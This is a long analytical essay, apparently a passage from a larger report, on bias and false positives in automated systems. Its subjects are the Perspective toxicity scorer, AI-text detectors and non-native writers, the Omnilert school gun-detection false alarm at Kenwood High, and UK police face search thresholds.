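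The comparison between drag queens and white nationalists combines two different failures. The drag queens' scores were high because they used words such as "bitch", which are usually rude. In Leiden University's *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020), Eduard Fosch Villaronga describes "bitch" as a term of endearment among drag queens. The white nationalists' scores could be low because a person can argue for racial separation in polite language. Jigsaw built Perspective to detect rudeness, not hate speech, so a website that used the score to find hateful accounts would add a context failure of its own to the filter's mistakes about drag queens.

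No threshold can separate "hey, bitch" sent by a friend from the same words sent by a stalker, because Perspective gives the same text the same score whoever wrote it. Telling them apart requires information from outside the text. Even knowing the writer's group may not be enough. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) notes that people's willingness to reclaim a slur varies with their age, gender identity, sexual orientation and history with the word. It can also be acceptable for people outside the group to quote or discuss a slur.

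One approach is to guess the writer's identity from their writing. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to predict whether the writer of an Italian or Spanish text belonged to the LGBTQ community, and fed what it had learned into a second model that looked for reclaimed slurs. The combination did about as well as a strong ordinary model, which is not a good enough reason for a website to compute its users' likely sexual orientation. Hartmann and colleagues want future filters to take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, but they recognise that this means holding more personal data about people who are already vulnerable.

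### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw will run Perspective until December 31, 2026, and won't help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The announcement attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective, and argue that its errors will outlast it. Developers of language models used it to remove "toxic" text from their training data. If Perspective wrongly flagged African American English and LGBTQ writing more often than other text, the models had less of that writing to learn from. Some researchers then used Perspective to grade the finished models, but those tests couldn't reveal errors that Perspective had also introduced into the training data. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service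 Harms* (2025) makes the same point about filtering in general.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how large the effect is in current models. Hartmann and colleagues describe their evidence for the self-reinforcing loop as qualitative. They also caution that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be worse.

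Its scores were also unstable. Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it, and when researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The example sentences from 2017 and 2019 may therefore score differently today. The errors also extended beyond English. German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages, while one abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. Such false negatives leave Hindi speakers exposed to abuse that the filter would have caught in English. Hartmann and colleagues have published the tool's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text to keep it open to study.

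The replacements have some of the same faults. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions. Its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

### Language models as moderators

Many newer filters, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models that take a written policy as input along with the comment. A website could write the policy to allow reclaimed slurs or have the model consider dialect, without collecting thousands of new examples. The disadvantage, according to Hartmann and colleagues, is that whoever writes the policy now decides what counts as abuse, and few people keep careful records of changes to its wording.

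The bias that Sap and colleagues found can persist when language models replace human raters. For *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, researchers had models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate-speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers applied labels such as "hate" and "abuse" to African American English more often than to standard English, and produced more false positives on it. GPT-4 and Llama-3 are now old, and newer models may do better.

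Dialect prejudice also appears outside moderation. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models text in African American English or standard English that didn't mention race, and asked for judgements about the writer. The models were more likely to match writers of African American English with low-status jobs, and to convict them or sentence them to death in hypothetical trials. When asked about Black people directly, the same models tended to be complimentary. Training models to avoid openly racist statements evidently doesn't stop them from associating a dialect with failure and crime.

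The study used a hypothetical trial rather than a deployed system and tested nothing newer than GPT-4, so the models of 2026 may not give the same answers. Dialect is still a problem in more recent work. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) concerns models that replace the dialect without telling the user. An employer who asked such a model to summarise a job interview could end up with words the applicant never used.

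### Why simple English can look machine-made

AI-text detectors became popular soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as teachers wanted to know whether their students had written their own essays. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of them as AI-generated. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. For 88 essays by American eighth-graders, the average false positive rate was about 5%.

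Liang and colleagues blame a measure called perplexity, which describes how predictable a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text and gives a probability to each word, based on the words before it. After "My teacher gave me good", it might give "advice" a probability of 30% and "ammunition" almost none. For a text of *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

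exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*).

A text's perplexity would be 10 if a language model gave every word a probability of one in ten, and 50 if it gave every word a probability of one in fifty. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity, and a detector can flag any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. But people writing in a second language also tend to choose common words and simple constructions, because those are the ones they know. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

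To test this explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's. The false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When they had ChatGPT simplify the American essays to read like a non-native speaker's, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

The first of these results is more convincing, because the detectors flagged far fewer essays after ChatGPT had edited them, even though the editing made them more machine-written. The second is ambiguous because ChatGPT had also rewritten the American essays, so a detector that flagged them was arguably right. A fairer test would have had a person simplify the essays.

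The two groups of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. TOEFL candidates answer set questions in an exam, while the eighth-graders were younger and had other assignments, so part of the gap could come from the type of essay. The researchers also compared writers who had the same task, using the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by an AI conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' ratings. That supports the explanation, although the statistical evidence is modest and low perplexity is not itself a false accusation.

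The detectors were also easy to evade. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college application essays and then told it to "elevate" them with literary language. The highest detection rate fell from 100% to 13%. These detectors were therefore more likely to flag an honest student with a small vocabulary than a cheat who added one line to a prompt.

### Is the 2023 result out of date?

In 2026, several Black authors were accused of using AI in their books, and some commentators responded that AI detectors were racist. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a researcher who studies the effect of AI on literature, disputes this in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?* (2026). He calls the claim that today's detectors are biased against non-native writers "ludicrous". He says the 2023 findings of bias may have been true at the time, before the detectors Pangram and GPTZero existed, and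 that he knows of no research showing racial bias in the best current detectors. He also cites a September 2026 Bloomberg article as reporting that an audit found Pangram to be among the most reliable.

He is wrong about GPTZero, which launched in January 2023 and was one of the seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested. His broader point about age is fair. Most of the seven relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and Liang and colleagues warned that detectors based on newer models might behave differently. Some more recent citations can look like new evidence when they are not. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang's dissertation, repeats the 61% figure from the same 91 essays.

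Chakrabarty's best evidence compares one writer's earlier and later work. After an article in The Atlantic questioned whether a Zimbabwean writer had used AI for a prize-winning story, Chakrabarty ran some of the writer's other work through Pangram. It rated two stories from 2018 and 2021 as entirely human and a blog post from 2025 as entirely AI-generated. If the detector were reacting to a Zimbabwean style of English, it should have flagged the early stories too. The comparison is sensible because the writer's background stays the same, but two correct results are compatible with almost any error rate and can't establish how he wrote the later work. Chakrabarty wonders whether the writer had used Grammarly, an editing tool that now includes generative AI.

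His general test for bias is too easy to pass. He argues that a racist detector would flag most or all African books. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of African books and 0.5% of American ones would be badly biased but still clear 95% of the African books. An audit that reported only an overall error rate could also miss this disparity.

He is also answering a somewhat different question. Liang and colleagues were concerned with students who lack the large vocabularies and professional editors of published novelists, many of whom have written in English all their lives. Pangram could be fair to Black novelists and still wrongly flag a Chinese teenager's exam essay.

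Some evidence suggests that false accusations of using AI fall unevenly on students by race. *Black Students Are Disproportionately Falsely Accused Of Using AI To Cheat* (Linly, 2026) reports a 2024 Common Sense Media poll in which 20% of Black teenagers said their work had been wrongly identified as AI-generated, compared with 7% of white and 10% of Latino teenagers. Among those whose work a teacher had wrongly flagged, 79% said it had also gone through detection software.

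The poll can't show that the software was biased, because it relies on the teenagers' own accounts and teachers choose whose work to check. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of essays regardless of who wrote them. If a teacher checks every essay by Black students but only a third of those by white students, the Black students will face three times as many false accusations per essay. A better detector would reduce the number of false accusations but not change the ratio.

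The 2023 result still holds for the tools it tested, and its explanation probably applies to any detector that relies heavily on perplexity. The 61% shouldn't be used as an estimate for detectors in 2026. Chakrabarty's evidence doesn't show that the best of them have solved the problem, though they may well have. A convincing test would use far more than 91 essays, all written by second-language students before ChatGPT, and would report the false positive rate for those students separately. A detector that flagged none of the 91 could still have an actual false positive rate of about 3%. At a university that checks 10,000 such essays a year, that rate would put students under suspicion for about 300 essays they had written themselves.

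## School gun detection and the Kenwood High School false alarm

A false alarm from a gun detector can bring armed police within minutes, whereas a teacher has days to check one from an AI-text detector. On October 20, 2025, at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, police pointed guns at Black teenagers who were waiting for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating Doritos, and the school's camera system had mistaken what he was holding for a gun.

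### From the camera to the police

The system, Gun Detect, comes from Omnilert, a Virginia security company. The school district started using it in 2023 and has a three-year contract worth $2.6 million, according to The Baltimore Banner. It runs on the district's existing security cameras. The district said it has more than 7,000 cameras, while Maryland's Inspector General for Education, whose office investigated the incident, said it has 9,500.

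An alert is supposed to go through four stages. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the first two, and Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police, describes the other two.

1. The software scores objects that might be guns and raises an alert if a score reaches a threshold.
2. Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and either discard the alert or forward it.
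3. The district's safety office reviews the alert and either validates or cancels it.
4. If the office validates the alert, it notifies the police, who send officers.

Principals and some other employees receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only for their information. The district expects them to leave the decision to the safety office.

The joint statement gives these times for the evening of October 20:

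| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department employee review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, the officer calls the local precinct. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

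By then Allen had finished his snack and put the bag in his pocket, according to FOP Lodge 4's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* (2025), a police union's reprint of an early news report. He said that officers aimed their guns at him, ordered him to the ground and handcuffed him, then searched him over the hood of a police car and found the bag.

### Where the checks failed

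The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. He was holding an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers" near his hip or pocket. Omnilert said the bag looked like a gun because of how the light fell on it and other problems with the image. When police showed Allen the picture, he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

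The inspector general's report states that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". This hardly excuses the error, since the software still raised a gun alert for a boy without a gun, but what triggered the alert matters for fixing the system. If the hand was the main cue, adding photos of chip bags to the training data would do little, and the developers would need photos of people holding many different ordinary things at hip level.

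Omnilert's reviewers were the second check, and they forwarded the alert. The company and the district said afterwards that the technology had worked as intended. They have a point in that such a system is supposed to pass doubtful images to people who can look more closely. The district's safety staff did so and decided within two minutes that there was no threat.

The principal, the only person who acted on the alert, did not notice at first that it had been cancelled. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone this way could overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators about noticing that text only after watching the video, trying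 to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

It's hard to criticize this part harshly. A principal who thinks there is an armed student outside and can't reach the safety office will probably call the police, and most parents would want them to. The mistake was easy to make because the district sent alerts to people who weren't supposed to act on them, in a format that could hide the correction.

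The police were the last check, and they had less information than the safety office. Three trained people had already dismissed the image, but the first officer received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. A police department employee had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal made the report, but that evidently didn't stop the precinct from sending officers. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once police are involved.

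The "gun" label at Kenwood was a context failure because the principal and the police treated an alert meant for a trained reviewer as a report of an armed person. The same label on this picture in a photo album would have been silly. For a Black teenager, being mistaken for a gunman also repeats an old accusation, whatever caused the software's error.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing the text messages with Omnilert's app so everyone sees the same display, and training staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and had already retrained its administrators in November. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* proposes a more direct fix, in which the police dispatch system records cancellations automatically and dispatchers must check an alert's status before sending anyone.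 This would probably have stopped the response at Kenwood despite the principal's mistake, and it doesn't depend on people remembering their training.

### What the students allege

Allen and three friends sued on November 17, 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law is one of the groups representing the students. No court has yet ruled on their claims, some of which go beyond the inspector general's findings.

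| | Inspector general, 2025 | Students' complaint, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the alert | The student's hand and the object's position | A bag of chips that the software scored as 90% likely to be a gun |
| The principal | Did not notice the cancellation, which was easy to miss on a phone | Never acknowledged the cancellation or checked whether the alert was still active |
| Alerts in general | Fewer than 1% of those sent to the district required notifying police | More than 99% were false positives |
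| Preparation | No attendance logs to confirm the training that staff described | No standards or protocols to protect students against false alerts |

According to the complaint, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), at least six police cars arrived, many of the officers had their guns drawn, and they handcuffed and searched all four students. One officer allegedly muttered "stupid AI cameras", and another allegedly thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem." The principal allegedly texted colleagues that a patrol car had "rolled through" and that the object was a bag of chips, followed by four laughing emojis, according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn* (2026).

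Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, quotes the students as saying that officials "unleashed this technology" on them without any protocols. That looks overstated, because the district had a procedure for rejecting false alerts and its safety office followed it correctly. But the district lacked a reliable way to stop a cancelled alert from reaching the police through somebody else. The students have a stronger case on that point, which the inspector general's findings support.

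The students are seeking damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Omnilert said it was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced". The district and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit.

### How often are the alerts wrong?

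The complaint equates "fewer than 1% of alerts required notifying police" with "more than 99% of alerts were false positives", but an alert can be correct without requiring a call to police. For example, the software is right to flag a replica gun in a drama class or a school resource officer's real gun, even though the safety office may decide not to call the police. Matthews notes that some of the alerts in Baltimore County involved replicas or other objects that deserved a closer look. It is unclear how many did, so the true share of false positives is also unclear, though it may well be high.

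The 1% figure also excludes most of what the software flags. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of flagged objects before they reached the district. Out of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district, and fewer than four required notifying the police. The software would evidently be unusable without the company's reviewers.

These figures also exclude guns that the software missed, because a missed gun produces no alert. The joint statement mentions examples in which Omnilert helped to "prevent bad outcomes" but gives no details.

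### One gun in a million

Most alerts would probably be false even if the software were very good, because guns are so rare in schools. Suppose the cameras record a million objects in people's hands, and only one is a gun. If the detector always recognises a gun and mistakes only one in 10,000 other objects for a gun, it will produce about 100 false alerts and one correct one.

| | Gun | Something else |
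|---|---|---|
| **Detector raises an alarm** | 1 | about 100 |
| **Detector stays silent** | 0 | about 999,900 |

There are about 100 false alarms for every gun, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being right. The detector is still 99.99% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be more accurate.

A low false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms, as an example with invented numbers shows. If each of 7,000 cameras records 1,000 objects a day, a rate of one in 10,000 means 700 false alarms a day across the district. Reviewers who discard 96% of them will still forward 28. If the detector produced a tenth as many false alarms, reviewers would forward about three a day, or one for every 55 of the district's 165 schools, and somebody could still miss the cancellation of any of them.

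The alleged score of 90% is easy to misread for the same reason. The software could give all 101 alarms in this example a score of 90%, even though only one was for a gun, and a principal may reasonably mistake that score for a 90% chance of a gun. The score could be read as a probability only if Omnilert had checked it against what people were really holding in ordinary school footage, with guns about as rare as they are where the software is used.

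### Can software that ignores race be biased?

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, thinks the system singles out Black people. He told WMAR that it wouldn't raise a false alarm for a white woman walking her dog on school property but would for a Black person doing the same. Others had complained to the inspector general that the software targeted students of colour.

The inspector general concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", because the software doesn't consider race or gender and concentrates on a moving object. The school district similarly says that all alerts are based on objects, not individuals.

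This reasoning shows that nobody programmed the software to treat Black students differently, but the software could still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Perspective, the comment filter, didn't receive anyone's race as an input either, and it still gave higher scores to harmless phrases in African American English. A gun detector analyzes an image that usually includes the hand as well as the object. A black phone stands out less against a dark hand than a pale one, so its outline may be harder to detect. If the training pictures of guns mostly showed dark-skinned people, the software could also have learned to use skin color as a clue.

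A low overall rate of false alarms could hide a much higher rate for Black students, as with the spam filter and the letters from Nigeria. The software's design documents would not show this, so someone would have to count the false alarms by race.

Nobody appears to have published such a count for Omnilert, so there is no public evidence that its error rates are unequal. One false alarm about a Black student can't show whether they are. Omnilert could test this without much difficulty by filming people with different skin tones holding the same phones, wallets and snack bags in the same positions and lighting. Because false alarms are rare, it should compare the detector's scores as well as the number of alarms, which would let it find a difference with far fewer pictures.

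The district could also sort its cancelled alerts by the apparent race of the person in each image. About 39% of its students are Black, so a much higher share of Black people among the false alarms would be a warning sign of bias, though it could also arise because some students spend more time in front of the cameras than others.

Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police if Allen and his teammates had been white, which a finding about the software can't answer. The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, locates the bias in the adults' reactions. It notes that Black students receive 62% of the district's suspensions and that police in the county's schools arrest them at 2.7 times the rate of white students. Those figures make the question reasonable, but they are district-wide averages and are little evidence of what the principal was thinking at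 7:17 that evening.

### The thermometer that Google labelled a gun

The best-known evidence that skin colour can affect whether a classifier labels an object as a gun comes from a different product, Google's Vision service. AlgorithmWatch tested it on pictures of hand-held thermometers in April 2020, when officials were checking travellers' temperatures because of Covid-19. Kayser-Bril describes two comparisons in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*.

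The first comparison used two photos. The service labelled a photo of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun" and a similar photo of a light-skinned person "electronic device". This is weak evidence, because the two photos also differ in angle, lighting and device. The second comparison used a single photo. When the testers put a salmon-coloured overlay on the dark-skinned hand, the label changed from "gun" to "monocular". (AlgorithmWatch has elsewhere given the new label as "tool".) The object and the grip were the same in both versions, so the overlay must have caused the label to change.

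The overlay may have changed more than the apparent skin colour. A flat patch of colour can also hide shadows and the lines between fingers, which may help make a grip look like a grip on a pistol. The testers could have checked this by putting a dark overlay on a light hand to see whether "gun" appeared. The service's training data also probably contained very few such thermometers, and an image model with weak evidence about an object relies on whatever surrounds it. Kayser-Bril mentions earlier models that labelled dogs as wolves when there was snow behind them.

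He suggests that dark-skinned people appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data, which is plausible, but nobody outside Google could check it. Google apologised and said that its investigation had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones", with no evidence of systemic bias. Agathe Balayn, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, tried several images herself and thought the case might be one of "inaccuracy without a statistical bias", but a handful of images is too few to show whether the errors were biased. The "gun" label was gone within three days of the test.

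Deborah Raji, then at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, warned that weapon detectors in American schools could easily have the same biases, because most were similar to Google's service. Omnilert's software has its own training data and a much narrower task, so the thermometer test is a good reason to test it but doesn't show what the result would be.

### People also mistake objects for guns

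The usual remedy for an unreliable detector is to have a person check its alerts, but people's judgements about guns can also depend on race. Psychologists showed this long before schools bought gun-detection software.

In *Prejudice and Perception* (2001), Keith Payne briefly showed students a Black or a white face, then a picture of a gun or a hand tool, and asked them which object they saw. With no time limit, they recognised guns faster after a Black face than after a white one. When they had to answer within half a second, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face.

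*The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll et al., 2002) used a video game in which Black and white men appeared in ordinary settings such as parks, holding either a gun or something harmless like a phone, a wallet or a drinks can. Players had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". They were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black and quicker to spare an unarmed man if he was white. With less time to decide, they shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. In a later round with adults from the Denver area, Black and white players showed about the same bias, so the bias doesn't seem to require dislike of Black people, and knowing the stereotype may be enough to produce it.

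These results apply more to the officers at Kenwood than to anyone else who handled the alert. Omnilert's reviewers, the safety staff and the principal could all study a still image for longer than half a second, and Payne found few mistakes when people had time. The officers had to watch the hands of four teenagers after hearing that one had a weapon. Training may help somewhat. In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll and colleagues found that police officers also reacted at different speeds to Black and white targets but, unlike members of the public, did not set a lower threshold for shooting Black targets. All of these findings come from laboratory tasks in which people pressed buttons. Officers who have been told to expect a gun may do worse, especially if they treat an alert as proof, as some have done with face matches.

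### The gun nobody detected at Antioch

Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, had the same Omnilert system when a 17-year-old opened fire in its cafeteria on January 22, 2025, nine months before the Kenwood alarm. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded two others and then killed himself. The system raised no alarm before he fired.

On May 1, 2026, Antonyous Henin, one of the wounded students, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, his lawyers say Omnilert had advertised that its software could detect guns "before a shot is fired". They also say that after the shooting, the company removed words such as "reliably" from its website and added warnings about false alerts. These allegations are also untested.

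The school district and Omnilert give different reasons for the failure. The district said the gunman was too far from the cameras. Omnilert told WPLN News (*He survived the Antioch High shooting*) that the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and the company said it was pointing at another part of the room. Omnilert also believes the gunman kept the weapon hidden until he started shooting. The same camera later raised an alert for police officers' guns, which shows that the software was running but not that it would have recognised a distant handgun.

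If the gun was in the picture but too small to recognise, this was a false negative, and a lower threshold might have caught it but would have caused more false alarms elsewhere. If Omnilert is right, the software never received an image of the gun, so changing the threshold could not have helped. The remedy would be to run the software on more cameras, and the district has since added it to some. But running it on all of a school's cameras instead of a quarter of them would expose it to roughly four times as many phones, wallets and snack bags, and produce about four times as many false alarms. Even then, a camera can't detect a gun in a backpack, and if a gun appears only a second before the first shot, there is no time for two sets of reviewers and a call to the police.

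## Police face search in the United Kingdom

Police face search can implicate someone who was never near the scene, unlike a gun detector, which can only raise a false alarm about a person on camera. The software compares a suspect's photo with photos of millions of other people and returns the closest matches. British police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post that draws on a police inspectorate's report. CaraComp sells face-comparison software.

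### How a search works

The Police National Database lets police forces across the UK share intelligence. It holds about 19 million custody images, which are photos that police take of people they have detained. Police have been able to search them by face since 2013, using software from the company Cognitec. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of that software describes the procedure. (The Home Office is the ministry in charge of policing in England and Wales.)

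An officer starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, called the probe image, which may come from a security camera, a doorbell, a phone or social media. The software scores custody images by how closely they resemble the probe image and returns a list of candidates. One setting limits the number of candidates, and another sets the minimum score.

A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye. If one appears to match, the operator passes it to the investigating officer, who reviews it again and is supposed to look for other evidence. The Home Office says that police treat the results as intelligence, not as evidence, and never act on a match alone.

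If the police have never detained the suspect, every candidate from the database is the wrong person. The threshold allows a search to return no candidates. Without it, the software would always return its closest matches, much as CLIP assigns a label even when none fits.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested this software for the Home Office and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The researchers used photos of 401 people aged 12 to 76, most from acting and extras agencies and the rest teenage volunteers from the police cadets. The photos included custody-style portraits, selfies, and pictures taken indoors and outdoors with phones and cameras. The researchers searched for these people in a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photos from London's Metropolitan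 Police. They had chosen about 30,000 images each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

The test included 3,513 searches for people who had a photo in the database and 3,914 for people who didn't. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were there. These results alone would have shown practically no difference between groups.

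The differences appeared when the researchers applied a threshold and looked at searches for people who weren't in the database.

| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
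| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, about one in ten searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned someone else, compared with one in 2,500 for white people. The rate of these false matches was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive in the test, but it also made the software miss more people who were in the database. It found 99.0% of Asian men but only 83.0% of Black men. No setting in the table gives all groups equal rates for both kinds of error. A missed match is usually worse for the victim of the crime than for the suspect.

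The gap in false positive rates between Black women (9.9%) and white women (0.1%) is much too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The rate for Black women comes from photos of 60 people and could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. The margin of error on the rate for white women is as large as the rate itself, as would be expected if all the false positives came from one person's photos. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that at certain settings the software produces false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That is a fair description of the measured rates, but a few more false positives among the white women could have halved the ratio.

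### What the false positive rate counts

The false positive rate in this test is

(searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold) ÷ (all searches),

counting only searches for people who have no photo in the database. A rate of 9.9% for Black women therefore doesn't mean that 9.9% of Black women in the database come under suspicion, or that 9.9% of the matches police receive for Black women are wrong. The share of wrong matches also depends on the base rate, meaning how often the person police are looking for is in the database at all, and the test couldn't measure that.

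The formula counts a search once whether it returns one stranger or fifty. It leaves out strangers who appear on a list with the right person. It also doesn't measure what the operator does next, because the researchers tested only the software.

The groups in the table describe the person in the probe image, but a false match harms only the stranger whose custody photo the software returns. The two usually belong to the same group, because most of the faces that resemble a Black woman's belong to other Black women. The people harmed by the errors counted in the 9.9% are therefore mostly Black women whom the police have previously detained, perhaps for something unrelated.

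These percentages are not estimates for the real system. The real database has about 100 times as many images as the test database, so the software has more chances to find a lookalike. At the same threshold, false positives should be more common, although the mix of people is also different. The test's probe images were unusually good too. Each face was sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while cameras above shop doors tend to produce worse images.

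### What the average hides

The overall rate at a threshold of 0.8 was 2.7% because the test included similar numbers of people from each group. A force that mostly searches for white people would get a much lower figure from the same software. Suppose it runs 10,000 searches for people who aren't in the database, 85% of them for white people, 9% for Asian people and 6% for Black people.

| | Searches | False positive rate | Searches returning a stranger |
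|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8,500 | 0.04% | about 3 |
| Asian | 900 | 4.0% | 36 |
| Black | 600 | 5.5% | 33 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.7% | about 72 |

The force could report a false positive rate of 0.7%, but that figure would not show that white people account for 85% of the searches and less than 5% of the false positives.

The 5.5% rate for Black people is also a misleading average, because the laboratory recruited 60 Black women and 51 Black men, while Black men outnumber Black women by more than eight to one in the arrest figures that the researchers cite. If searches followed the arrest figures, the rate for Black people would fall to about 1.4%, because the software made few false positives for Black men. The rate for Asian people would rise to about 5.1%, because the software made more false positives for Asian men than for Asian women, although the estimate for Asian men is very imprecise.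 A force that used only the table by race would expect its false positives to be split about equally between Black and Asian people, when most of them might involve Asian men.

The National Physical Laboratory did a related calculation at a threshold of 0.7, again assuming that police search for people in proportion to arrests. Asian men would be 27% of the strangers at the top of the list, though they make up about 7% of arrests, while White men would be 29% of the strangers and make up 69% of arrests. Black women would be 9% of the strangers, compared with 37% when the searches were evenly balanced. The researchers conclude that whom police search for can affect the outcome more than the software's bias. A force with unbiased software would still put more innocent Black people on its lists if it searched for Black suspects more often.

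### Why police reversed the higher threshold

The Home Office published these results in December 2025 and said it had acted on them. Wilding and Boffey then obtained documents showing that police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024, when they learned from an earlier review by the same laboratory that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under.

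The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, responded by ordering a higher threshold. According to the documents, this greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" was now producing results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

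The police reasonably argued that a candidate list only starts an inquiry, and that an operator can discard a wrong face in seconds, while a missed match could leave a rapist free. The Home Office said that people are involved at every step and that trained officers review the results before anyone acts. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

The drop from 56% to 14% in searches that returned a possible match doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the share of correct matches by only about seven percentage points, which is too little to explain the loss of three quarters of the lists. Perhaps most of the lost lists contained only the wrong people, in which case the police lost little. Or real probe images may be so blurred that even correct matches get low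 scores, and the higher threshold removed many of them. The police could have found out by checking how many of a few hundred searches that returned a match only at the lower setting led to the right person. Nobody appears to have published such a check.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, said the reversal raised the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The word "convenience" is a little unfair to the officers, who were also worried about unsolved crimes, but they were defending a setting that they knew made unequal errors.

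The lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that the errors did no harm. The forces were reporting on themselves, and nobody knows how many people they questioned after a false match. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, agreed that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but attributed this more to "luck" than "design". The ICO, the country's data-protection regulator, was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police but learned of the bias only about a week before the public did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

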